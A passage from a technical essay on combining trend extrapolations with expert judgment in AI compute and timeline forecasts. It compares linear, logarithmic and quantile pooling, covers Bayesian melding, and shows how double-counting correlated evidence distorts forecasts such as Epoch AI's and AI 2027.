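Moore's law is a pattern in past data that doesn't guarantee the next doubling. A sceptic can object that a forecaster who extends falling prices for decades, past the point where transistors can no longer shrink, is assuming that an unknown technology will arrive on time. The forecaster is then assuming the same continued progress that the forecast predicts. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives this objection some support. It finds that Moore's law described the era of single microprocessors well but is not very informative about changes from one kind of chip to another.

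Physical limits on chips matter little to a forecast of training compute over a few years. Training compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Better chips account for 0.17 of that, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, a gap of 2 OOM would take 3.8 years to close instead of 2.9.

Physical limits are a serious objection to extending a trend over fifty years. The usual reply is that computing performance kept rising as the technology moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But those are only a handful of transitions, and we know about them because they succeeded. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability that a successor technology will arrive in time. If she puts it at 50%, half of her simulated paths continue at Cotra's rate and gain 3 orders of magnitude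 in performance per dollar over 25 years, while the other half level off after perhaps 1. Someone who thinks the probability is only 20% can change that figure and keep the rest of the model.

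## Should a model's distribution and an expert's be averaged or multiplied?

Once a forecaster has widened the uncertainty around her trend and set any ceiling, she has one distribution for the future growth rate, and the expert's estimate is a second. A timeline model can draw from only one distribution per input, so she has to merge them. In the running example, the widened trend gives 0.62 ± 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and the invented expert gives 0.40 ± 0.10.

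### Three rules, three answers

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two densities, F₁ and F₂ the matching cumulative distributions, and w the weight on the first source. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the average of the quantiles are

$$f_{\text{lin}}(r) = w f_1(r) + (1-w) f_2(r)$$

$$f_{\text{log}}(r) \propto f_1(r)^{w}\, f_2(r)^{1-w}$$

$$F_{\text{quant}}^{-1}(p) = w F_1^{-1}(p) + (1-w) F_2^{-1}(p)$$

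The linear pool averages the heights of the two curves at every growth rate. The logarithmic pool multiplies the heights, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. Quantile averaging instead averages the two growth rates at each percentile. For example, the trend's 5th percentile is 0.37 and the expert's is 0.24, so the combined 5th percentile is 0.30.

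With equal weights, the running example gives:

| Rule | Mean, OOM a year | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance of 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.27–0.81 | 15% |
| Quantile average | 0.51 | 0.125 | 0.30–0.72 | 6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.27–0.66 | 2% |

Over five years, the upper ends of the three ranges compound to growth of about 11,000x, 3,800x and 2,000x.

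The widths differ because only the linear pool widens when the trend and the expert disagree about the centre. If the expert expected no growth at all, the linear pool's standard deviation would double to 0.34, while the other two standard deviations would not change. If she agreed with the trend on the centre, all three would be between 0.12 and 0.13.

The logarithmic pool has a lower mean because it gives more weight to the narrower distribution. For normal curves, its precision is the weighted average of the two precisions, here 0.5 × 44 + 0.5 × 100 = 72. The expert's distribution contributes 50 of the 72, so it has 69% of the weight in the mean, although the nominal weights are equal. The full Bayesian product has the same mean. *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021) describes it as the special case of logarithmic pooling in which every source has a weight of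 1. Those weights are twice the ones used here, so the product's standard deviation is only 0.083.

The two methods differ most in the tails. At a growth rate of 0.80, the trend's density is 1.3 and the expert's is 0.0013. The linear pool averages them to get 0.65. The logarithmic pool takes their geometric mean, 0.04, and rescales it to 0.06, about a tenth of the linear pool's density.

### Why the linear pool comes out too wide

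A forecast is *calibrated* if outcomes fall within its ranges as often as its stated probabilities imply. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that a linear pool (a weighted average) of differing calibrated forecasts is always too wide, generalising their 2010 result for yes-or-no events.

Their proof uses the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each of many past outcomes fell. For a calibrated source, those percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The linear pool's percentile is the average of its members' percentiles, so an outcome at the trend's 80th percentile and the expert's 40th is at the pool's 60th. This average varies less than the members' percentiles do, unless they always move together. Outcomes therefore bunch in the middle of the pool's distribution, and its tails are fatter than they need to be.

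The same mechanism is an advantage if the members are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan think it helps explain why linear pooling works well in practice. Suppose the forecaster forgets to widen the trend and uses its raw standard error of 0.041. The linear pool's mean stays at 0.51, and its standard deviation falls from 0.17 to 0.13. The logarithmic pool's mean rises from 0.47 to 0.59, and its standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.05. A linear pool is therefore much safer for a forecaster who is unsure of the widths, but one who widens the trend generously and then averages has allowed for some of the same error twice.

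Statisticians can correct the excess width. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a *spread-adjusted* pool that multiplies each member's spread by a factor c before averaging, with c below 1 for calibrated or underconfident members. Setting c to 0.8 would reduce the running example's standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.15. No value of c could reduce it below 0.11, because c doesn't move the two centres. Another correction passes the averaged cumulative probability through a beta distribution, which can make the combined distribution narrower or wider. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), forecasters use this method less than the plain linear pool, and they have to estimate its parameters from past forecasts. There are only a handful of past forecasts for AI inputs, compared with thousands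 at weather services, so a forecaster would have to choose c by judgment too.

### New data and vetoes

The usual theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the forecaster pools the two distributions and then updates by Bayes' rule on new data, or updates each distribution first and then pools. Suppose training compute grows by 0.62 OOM in the next year, with a yearly scatter of 0.10. The logarithmic pool gives 0.56 in either order, while the linear pool gives 0.59 if she pools first and 0.57 if she updates first.

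Statisticians call a rule with this property *externally Bayesian*. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, among rules that depend only on the sources' densities at each value, only the logarithmic pool with weights summing to one has it. The proof assumes that every source updates on the same data, and *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that the result does not apply when each source has data of its own.

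The linear pool's inconsistency is also less of a defect than it looks. If the forecaster pools before updating, the new observation raises the trend's weight from 50% to 72%, because the trend predicted it better than the expert did. Pooling after updating leaves the weights at 50% and ignores how well each source predicted the observation. If the weights are the probabilities that each source is right, they should change, so the forecaster should pool first.

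The logarithmic pool has a serious weakness, which is that one source can rule out an outcome on its own. If the expert declares growth above 0.60 impossible, the product is zero there regardless of the trend, whereas the linear pool would still give that region a 28% chance. Lowering the expert's weight doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A forecaster who truncates a distribution at a ceiling before multiplying therefore lets whoever chose the ceiling rule out everything above it, perhaps without noticing.

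The logarithmic pool can also give inconsistent answers about a total and its parts. Suppose the trend's 0.62 consists of 0.45 ± 0.14 from spending and 0.17 ± 0.05 from cheaper hardware, and the expert's 0.40 consists of 0.25 ± 0.06 and 0.15 ± 0.08. Pooling the totals gives 0.47. Pooling spending and hardware separately and adding the results gives 0.45, with a smaller standard deviation. The linear pool avoids this inconsistency as long as it averages each source's whole joint distribution. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) acknowledges this advantage but doesn't consider it decisive, and prefers the logarithmic pool when the sources are certain to rest on distinct data. But in that case, weights that sum to one discard evidence, so the full product is the better choice.

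### Averaging quantiles

Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, showed that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), and always a lower variance. They also found that the quantile average did better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide.

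Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, got a much less favourable result from 49 studies in which experts answered questions with known answers. Quantile averages were the most precise of the combinations he compared, but a statistical test at the 5% level would reject them as inaccurate in 28 of the studies. When he weighted experts by their performance on test questions, the test would reject the result in only three. Cooke developed that weighting method himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

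The two findings are compatible if the two groups of experts differ. Professional inflation forecasters make the same kind of forecast every quarter and soon see the result. An expert forecasting the next five years of AI compute has had no such practice, and is probably more like the experts in Cooke's studies. In the running example, averaging the quantiles gives a standard deviation of 0.125, midway between the two sources' 0.15 and 0.10. If both sources are overconfident, the quantile average is too, whereas the linear pool at least adds width when they disagree.

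With three or more sources, a forecaster can take the median instead of the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes using the middle cumulative probability at each value, and shows that this is better calibrated than averaging when the experts are independent and calibrated. If we add the forecaster who reasons from company budgets and expects 0.70 ± 0.10, the trend's cumulative probability lies between the two people's at almost every value. The median is then almost exactly the trend's own distribution, and the two people's opinions hardly affect it.

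### Choosing the weights

A weight means something different under each rule. In a linear pool it can be the probability that a source is right, whereas in a logarithmic pool it is an exponent whose effect also depends on the width of the source's distribution. There, the trend would need a weight of 69% to influence the centre as much as the expert does. A forecaster who widens the trend to 0.15 out of doubt and then gives it a weight of 25% has penalised it twice, and the combined rate falls to 0.43.

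*Combining probability distributions* (2015) examines three ways to calculate the weights for the logarithmic pool: choose the weights that make the pool as spread out as possible (maximum entropy), choose those that keep it close to every source, or put a prior on the weights and update it with data. In the running example, maximum entropy gives the trend all the weight, simply because the expert is more confident and including her distribution would narrow the pool. A prior on the weights is more sensible, but updating it requires observed outcomes. Without them, the choice of weights is subjective, as *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* acknowledges.

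The weights of a logarithmic pool don't have to sum to one either. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) allows any total of at least one. In the running example, equal weights of 0.75 give a standard deviation of 0.096, between the 0.12 from weights that sum to one and the 0.083 from the full product. A higher total means treating more of the two sources' evidence as separate.

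### Beliefs about a model's output

Experts often have a view about a model's result and none about its inputs. Someone may feel sure that total training compute won't grow more than 3x a year without having an opinion on chip prices. *Bayesian melding*, which David Poole and Adrian Raftery proposed in 2000, is a method for such cases. *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (2007) sets out the steps:

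1. Draw inputs θ from their prior and run the model on each draw. The results form the *induced* prior p\*(ρ) on the output ρ.
2. Write down the expert's *direct* prior p(ρ) on the same output.
3. Combine the two with a logarithmic pool, giving the induced prior a weight of α.
4. Reweight the original draws so that their outputs follow the pooled distribution.

The last step multiplies the weight of each draw by

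$$\left(\frac{p(\rho)}{p^*(\rho)}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

so a draw counts for less if its output is less plausible to the expert than to the model.

In the running example, the model adds spending growth of 0.45 ± 0.14 to hardware progress of 0.17 ± 0.05, for a total of 0.62 ± 0.15. The expert gives only a total, 0.40 ± 0.10. Melding with α at one half puts the total at 0.47, as before. It also lowers spending growth from 0.45 to 0.32 and hardware progress from 0.17 to 0.15, with the larger correction going to the more uncertain input. This is reasonable if the expert's doubts could be about either input. If she specifically expects chips to stop improving, melding adjusts the wrong input, and the forecaster should ask her about chips instead.

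In the HIV projections, expert opinion set limits on the output. Melding then discards the input combinations whose simulated epidemics break those limits and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Here the veto is useful because experts can rule out an absurd epidemic more easily than describe a likely one. *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015) describes the same kind of pool for household electricity, combining a model of one household's appliances with information about the population.

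A timeline model could use melding in the same way, with the date of transformative AI (TAI) as the output. But an expert's strong opinion about the date could then change measured growth rates without readers noticing. Publishing the inputs before and after melding would at least show the change.

### Economic growth to the year 2300

The most thorough example of combining a statistical model with expert judgment comes from climate economics. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) worked with the research institute Resources for the Future on *The Social Cost of Carbon*. To estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, they needed projections of economic growth for nearly three centuries.

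Rennert and colleagues used a statistical model by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson, which was fitted to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and produced 2,000 equally likely sets of growth paths. Its tails were implausible. At the top end, growth of 5% a year until 2300 would give the world an average income of more than $10 billion per person. Rennert and colleagues set limits based on the most extreme growth on record and the experts' own ranges, then replaced any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. This changed less than 1% of values in each tail.

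They also interviewed ten economists for about two hours each. The economists gave five percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, for income per person in the rich countries of the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They could consult historical data but did not see the model's results, so they could not just adjust its numbers.

Rennert and colleagues scored nine experts on 11 questions with known answers to set their weights. Six passed a test of statistical accuracy and received weights from 3% to 30%. Maximising the combined score would have given one expert all the weight, but the result would have depended heavily on that person. The equal-weight average was also accurate, but it was less informative than any single expert, and by their rule of thumb its 90% ranges were about 1.7 times as wide as those of the weighted version. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem predicts this excess width.

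The linear pool also caused a problem because it keeps every scenario that any expert includes. One expert had included events that would end civilisation, and these pulled the combined distribution so far towards the extremes that Rennert and colleagues excluded that expert's figures as outside the scope of the survey.

They then combined the experts' and the model's distributions in a linear pool. The experts' weight rises linearly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, reaching about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. This follows advice from the US National Academies to rely more on judgment at longer horizons.

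The pooled distribution supplies targets, and an algorithm reweights the 2,000 sets of paths to meet them. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 fall below some level of income in 2100, but the target gives incomes below that level only a 5% chance. The 200 then share 5% of the probability instead of 10%, so each counts half as much. Since correcting one year disturbs the others, the algorithm goes through the four years repeatedly until all the targets hold. Apart from the trimmed extremes, the paths don't change, so they keep the model's detail on how countries grow together, even though the experts never discussed most of those countries.

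The reweighting lowered projected growth and narrowed its range, because the experts' combined median was below the model's in all four years and their range was narrower. From 2200 on, the experts alone determine the distribution. Their 98% range for average growth to 2300 is −0.6% to 4.4% a year, which still spans outcomes from an 81% fall in income to a 170,000-fold rise.

Here the statistical model's distribution was wider than the experts', so adding judgment narrowed the forecast's range. The National Academies had worried that historical data alone could not capture the variability of the distant future. Nobody can yet say whether the narrower forecast was an improvement. In the same project's population forecasts, judgment widened the range. Nine demographers found the range for fertility in 2300 too narrow, so the forecasters added a random walk to the model.

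The design carries over to AI better than the schedule of weights does. Someone forecasting AI could reweight simulated paths of compute, hardware and algorithms to match an expert's percentiles for total compute. But the known trends in AI have changed pace every few years, so the expert's weight would have to rise within years rather than over most of two centuries.

### Two rules in one review

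Epoch AI used both averaging and multiplying in a review of published timelines for transformative or general AI. The forecasts it covers are several years old, but the method is still instructive. Eight staff members weighted five model-based forecasts by how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially right. They separately weighted five judgment-based forecasts, from surveys, forecasting groups and individuals, by how well calibrated they expected each to be.

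Epoch AI pooled the models linearly because they make competing assumptions about how AI develops. This method multiplies each model's probability of TAI by the chance that its assumptions are right, then adds the five results. For the judgments, Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to logarithmic pooling for a yes-or-no event. It thought it better to combine the information behind the judgments because each was already someone's overall view.

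The models gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089, and the judgments gave 57% and 2045. Hardly any of that gap comes from the choice of rule. Using the published figures for 2050, the judgments give 57% under both rules, while the models give 29% when averaged and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. (The published 27% differs because Epoch AI first fitted smooth curves to each forecast.)

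The weights matter more for 2050. Staff members gave Cotra's biological anchors model from 14% to 83% of the weight they put on models. The two people at the extremes would have put the chance by that date at about 16% and 41%.

Epoch AI nevertheless found that the models' aggregate was even more sensitive to the choice of aggregation rule than to the weights. This can happen because one model, with a weight of only 3%, has a median after the year 3000. Averaging the medians instead of the probabilities would have moved the combined median from 2089 to after 2100. Averaging quantiles, such as medians, is a poor choice for dates when some sources have very long tails.

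Rescaling the weights to sum to one also assigns no probability to all five models being wrong. Epoch AI sensibly did not merge its model-based and judgment-based totals, since people who forecast by judgment have usually read the models. Cotra, for example, is in both groups because one includes her model and the other her personal forecast.

### Rival accounts and repeated readings

Epoch AI's distinction is also a good guide for growth rates. If two surveyors measure the same distance and get different answers, the difference comes from measurement error and the truth is probably somewhere between them, so multiplying their distributions is right. But if one engineer expects a power shortage and another doesn't, the halfway outcome has no special support, and averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities.

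The invented expert is more like the engineer, because she expects growth in training compute to slow to the pace of chip sales, which may or may not happen within five years. If she had instead estimated growth from the companies' orders for the next five years, her 0.40 would be a second measurement of the same quantity as the trend, and multiplying would be reasonable.

Choosing the logarithmic pool when the linear pool would have been better is a larger mistake than the reverse. The logarithmic pool assigns 1.4 times as much probability density as the linear pool to growth of 0.47, which is the logarithmic pool's centre, but the linear pool assigns ten times as much to growth of 0.80. The logarithmic pool also leaves only a 2% chance of growth of 0.70 or more, although 0.70 is Epoch AI's newest estimate of the current rate for frontier language models.

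The best objection to the linear pool is that it can make a forecast too vague to use, especially if both distributions were already wide. A forecaster who is unsure whether the trend and the expert are readings of one quantity or rival accounts can average the two pools, weighting each by the probability that its description is right. If she gives 60% to readings of one quantity and 40% to rival accounts, the chance of growth of 0.70 or more is about 7%.

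## When does combining sources count the same evidence twice?

Suppose the invented expert had studied Epoch AI's chart before she gave her estimate of 0.40 ± 0.10 OOM a year. She started from a view of her own, based on chip sales, and updated it on the trend by Bayes' rule, using the widened standard deviation of 0.15. The trend then accounts for 44 of her stated precision of 100, which leaves 56 for her own information. Working backwards gives the rate she had in mind before she saw the chart:

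$$\frac{100 \times 0.40 - 44.4 \times 0.62}{55.6} \approx 0.22$$

Her 0.40 already combines the two sources correctly. A forecaster who treats it as a prior and updates on the trend again gets 0.47 ± 0.083, which is too close to the trend and too narrow. The second update gives the trend 62% of the weight instead of the correct 44%.

Experts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can see how much the chart influenced their estimates. The forecaster therefore has to allow for an overlap of unknown size between the two sources.

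### Two estimates with correlated errors

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two such forecasts in 1969. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the trend, σ₂ that of the expert, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The weight w on the trend that gives the smallest variance, and that variance v², are

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad v^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

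With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary precision rule. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) developed a model that combines whole distributions and allows for dependence between sources. He found the result quite sensitive to the strength of that dependence.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the trend | Combined rate, OOM a year | Standard deviation |
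|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.46 | 0.092 |
| 0.50 | 14% | 0.43 | 0.098 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| 0.80 | −24% | 0.35 | 0.098 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the trend hardly improves on the expert alone. At 0.67, or σ₂/σ₁, it adds nothing, as with the expert who had already updated on the chart. Above 0.67, the trend's weight turns negative because she must have relied on the trend more than was warranted, and the formula subtracts some of it. Negative weights depend on standard deviations that nobody knows exactly, so it is safer to keep the weight from going below zero.

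A forecaster can estimate the correlation ρ by asking the expert how much the trend influenced her. If she gave the trend a weight of a, and the rest of her information is independent of it, then ρ = aσ₁/σ₂. For example, a weight of one third gives a correlation of 0.5 when σ₁ is 1.5 times σ₂.

Errors can also be correlated when the expert has never seen the chart. If an unforeseen war or investment boom changes compute growth, the trend's forecast and the expert's will both be wrong in the same direction. A shared surprise with a standard deviation of 0.087 OOM a year is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5 without any shared data.

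Ignoring the correlation makes the central estimate of 0.47 only slightly less accurate. Its true standard deviation is 0.101, compared with 0.098 for the best weights. But the claimed standard deviation of 0.083 is too small, so a 90% range based on it would contain the outcome only about 83% of the time.

### What twenty experts are worth

The damage is much greater with many sources. If n experts each have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is the left-hand side of

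$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\,r\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The right-hand side is the variance for k independent experts, so the panel is worth k independent experts. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth slightly less than 2. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty are worth 6.9.

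If each of the twenty gives 0.40 ± 0.10, a forecaster who assumes they are independent gets a standard deviation of 0.022 for their average. Allowing for the correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.072, so that forecaster's 90% range would contain the outcome 39% of the time.

Experts tend to agree. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists measured correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine, who forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. If that were the correlation between their errors, which Clemen and Winkler's formula requires, the thirteen would be equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. The true number may be higher, because estimates also agree when everyone is right.

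Broomell and Budescu model each expert's estimate as a weighted average of clues plus random noise. If all the experts use the same weights, only the noise keeps them from agreeing perfectly. Their equations also imply that if two experts each use a single, different clue, their estimates are as correlated as the two clues, apart from noise. So the estimates of an expert who reads only METR's chart and one who reads only Epoch AI's capability index are not independent, because both sources describe largely the same AI models.

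Shared information can even put the correct combined estimate outside the range of the experts' estimates. Clemen (1987) reports some surprising effects of this sort of dependence in *Combining Overlapping Information*, and one can occur in the running example. Suppose two experts each start from a private view of 0.22, based on separate evidence, and update on the trend to reach 0.40 ± 0.10. Counting the trend once and both private views gives 0.34 ± 0.080, which is below either expert's figure. Each expert has a different reason to expect growth slower than the trend's 0.62, and two reasons should move the estimate further than one. If both had the same reason, such as the chart of chip sales, the answer would be 0.40 again.

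### Forecasters who have read each other

Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts separates models from judgments. The judgments often draw on models, as Holden Karnofsky's forecast does. They also overlap with one another. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety chose its members partly for their record on Metaculus, a forecasting site that the review lists separately.

Epoch AI's own weights overlap too. Staff members who gave more weight to Cotra's biological anchors model also tended to give more weight to her personal forecast, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the eight respondents. One respondent put 83% of the model weight on biological anchors and 47% of the judgment weight on Cotra, so combining the two would have counted much of her reasoning twice. Epoch AI also noted that how much readers should update on Cotra's later forecast depends on how much of its new evidence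 they had already considered.

Multiplying such forecasts as if they were independent is an error. Averaging them is not, as long as nobody reads their agreement as confirmation.

The same caution applies to several statistics from one dataset. METR found that time horizons double every 7 months at 50% success and every 7.5 months at 80%. These similar doubling times are not fully independent evidence, because METR estimates both horizons for each AI model from a single curve with only two parameters. Better performance on the hardest tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon.

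### One cause, several adjustments

A forecaster who worries about diminishing returns in chip manufacturing can adjust for them at several points. Suppose the price of computing has halved every 2.5 years over the long record. She fits only a recent period in which it halved every 3.5 years, lowers that rate by a fifth because chips are getting harder to improve, and then caps the total gain in computing per dollar at a factor of ten because transistors can't shrink forever. Her projected gain over 20 years falls from about 250x to 52x, then 24x, then 10x.

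The difficulty of improving chips is a fair reason to choose the slow period. Lowering that period's rate for the same reason wrongly counts the difficulty twice, because prices in the period already reflect it. Lowering the rate would require evidence of a further slowdown. The ceiling is fair if it is based on something other than the price record, such as the size of an atom.

Sometimes the same fact should enter a model twice. In the bearish scenario of Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection, slow chip progress ends the fast trend early but doesn't lower the growth rate afterwards, which returns to the same 20-month doubling time as in the other scenarios. That is 0.18 OOM a year, and cheaper computing accounts for only 0.08 OOM. Spending would have to grow 25% a year for decades to make up the rest, which conflicts with the reason for ending the fast trend. Epoch AI acknowledged that compute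 might grow substantially more slowly once budgets grow no faster than the economy, but left this out of the projection.

Slow chip progress brings the spending limit closer and also slows growth after the limit. Using a fact twice is double-counting only if both adjustments are for the same effect.

### The speed-up in METR's data

Lifland and Jurkovic used the same evidence twice in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. METR's time horizons had doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. They cite the faster pace to justify a current doubling time of 4.5 months, and again as empirical support for the 40% to 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth.

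Whether this is an error depends on what caused the speed-up.

| Explanation | Next doubling, months | Later doublings | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or a one-off gain | 7 | the same | 70 |
| A new, faster exponential | 3.5 | the same | 35 |
| Steady acceleration | 4.5 | each 10% shorter | 29 |

The last row uses the forecast's own settings and fits the long record reasonably well. Extended backwards, the accelerating curve has nine doublings in the previous 71 months, while METR's average implies about ten. A short doubling time and an accelerating shape can therefore both follow from one hypothesis, so it is fair to assume them together.

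The forecast gives the doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months and lists the shape of the path as a separate input, with no stated link between the two. An accelerating path that starts at 2.5 months implies thirteen doublings in the previous six years, which is too many. Such a path reflects the recent speed-up twice, in its very fast starting pace and in the increase of that pace. A better model would first draw an explanation for the speed-up and then draw a doubling time consistent with it.

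Part of the weight on acceleration rests on the argument that horizons get easier to double as tasks get longer. That argument doesn't depend on METR's data, so it can't count them twice. The chart itself gives little support for acceleration. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's statement that the speed-up was hard to distinguish from noise and could be a one-time boost.

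The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and it may count some of that help twice, because the measured trend may already include it. In 2025 the overlap was probably small. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster and that algorithms were half of overall progress. On those guesses, AI tools explain a speed-up of at most about 15%, while METR's pace had doubled. The overlap could be much larger for a trend fitted to later data, and a forecaster should then add only the help that goes beyond what AI already gave during the fitted period.

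The forecast's two methods also share evidence. The second method estimates how long AI systems would need to close several gaps between a research benchmark and real work. Lifland's median estimates for those gaps add up to about 42 months. Of those months, 18 come from the same horizon trend as the first method, and 7 come from a cost and speed estimate that the first method also uses in reduced form. Both methods pointed to 2027 or 2028, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would have been.

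### Borrowing precision from Moore's law

In its 2022 projection, Epoch AI set the growth rate before deep learning using the geometric mean of a fitted rate and a 20-month doubling time, which it associated with Moore's law. It wrote that it did this to "artificially increase our precision".

Taking the geometric mean of an estimate and a constant halves the error on a log scale, because the constant gets half the weight. In an invented example, resampling the data gives doubling times from 15 to 27 months. Averaging each with 20 months this way narrows the range to 17 to 23 months, and the range for growth over 30 years shrinks from 3.2 orders of magnitude to 1.6.

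Bayes' rule would not give this result in either of these two cases. If the 20-month figure were exact, it should get all the weight. If it were independent of the fit and equally uncertain, each should get half the weight, but the error would shrink only by a factor of 1.4.

Drawing on Moore's law is still legitimate in principle. Decades of data on chips are outside evidence about early training compute, which grew largely because chips improved. However, 20 months is also roughly the doubling time that Epoch AI had found in its own data on early AI models, a finding it described as in line with Moore's law. If Epoch AI took the constant from those data, the projection averaged an estimate with itself. If it took the constant from chips, it should have added an error bar for the difference between chip performance and training compute. It is unclear from Epoch AI's text which source it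 used. If it had stated a prior, such as 20 months give or take 3, and given the source, the projection would have been just as easy to calculate and much easier to check.

### Reducing the overlap

The cleanest way to avoid double counting is to use a judgment that predates the data. Epoch AI's review, for example, includes a Metaculus forecast from October 2022, well before METR published its chart in March 2025. Those forecasters knew about GPT-3, one of the early points on the chart, so there is still a small overlap. Old forecasts also omit everything else that people have learned since, and they rarely concern the quantity a model needs. The Metaculus users, for instance, forecast a date for general AI rather than a doubling time.

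Dividing the trend out of an expert's current belief, as at the start of this section, can recover her private view, but the result is sensitive to the standard deviation she gave the trend. If she had used 0.12 instead of 0.15, the calculation would give a private view of −0.10 OOM a year, meaning that she had expected training compute to shrink.

Asking the expert only for what the trend omits usually works better. The forecaster shows her the 0.62 and asks how much faster or slower the next five years will be, and why. If she answers 0.22 slower, give or take 0.10, the forecaster adds the two numbers instead of multiplying two distributions:

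$$0.62 - 0.22 = 0.40, \qquad \sqrt{0.041^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.108$$

This method uses the trend's raw standard error, because the expert's adjustment replaces the widening that would otherwise allow for future changes. However, people tend to adjust too little from a number they have just been shown, and the expert may subtract for an obstacle that was already slowing growth in the fitted years, which would count it twice.

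Holding back data is harder with people than with software, since an expert can't forget a chart they have already seen. It also reduces precision, since reserving half of a six-year record for the update makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. Updating on future data avoids double counting without holding anything back, because an estimate that the expert records today can't draw on next year's training runs.

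Modelling the correlation requires a value for ρ, which people can estimate. In experiments, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (*Assessing dependence*, 2000) found that correlations stated directly varied less than those derived from other kinds of question, and that averaging a judge's answers from several methods could help. With one expert and one trend, a rough value is good enough. In the running example, the combined standard deviation never exceeds 0.10, so a forecaster who can't estimate ρ can use the expert's own distribution. For a panel of twenty, the difference between correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 matters far more.

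Weights that sum to one prevent false precision without any estimate of ρ. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.083. But it leaves the centre at 0.47, when it should be 0.40 if the expert has fully used the trend. This error gets worse with more sources. If nine experts repeat one chart and a tenth has separate information, equal weights give the chart 90% of the total.

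Finally, the forecaster can keep a ledger that gives each piece of evidence one main place in the model.

| Evidence | Where it enters | Tempting second use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models, 2018–2024 | Fitted rate | The expert's estimate |
| Different rates from different choices of data | Widening factor | A low weight for the trend in the pool |
| Slower growth in chip sales | The expert's estimate | A longer lower tail, or a slowdown scenario |
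| Electricity supply in 2030 | Ceiling | Shading the rate |
| Faster growth of time horizons since 2024 | Choice of window | Weight on faster-than-exponential growth |

To check the ledger, the forecaster can remove one row and redo every input it influenced. If removing the chip sales data changes three inputs, she needs a separate reason for each. But a general impression, such as the feeling that AI is moving fast, may influence every number in the model without appearing in any row of the ledger.

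### Discarding the expert

A forecaster who worries too much about overlap may drop the expert and use the trend alone, at 0.62 ± 0.15. With a correlation of 0.5, the trend alone has 2.3 times the error variance of the best combination. A combination that ignores the correlation has only 1.05 times the best combination's error variance, although its stated range is too narrow. In this example, widening the range is a much better response to overlap than dropping the expert.

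Dependent experts are still useful because averaging cancels their individual noise. In two studies of probability judgments, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) found that the average of several judges' estimates was generally better than the individual estimates and held up reasonably well even in far from ideal conditions. With a correlation of 0.5, adding a second expert lowers the standard deviation of the average from 0.10 to 0.087, and adding eighteen more lowers it only to 0.072.

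The choice of the second expert matters more than the number of experts. Broomell and Budescu reproduce a formula by Robin Hogarth for how well the average of J experts tracks the truth:

$$\text{validity of the average} = \frac{\sqrt{J}\;\bar v}{\sqrt{1+(J-1)\,\bar r}}$$

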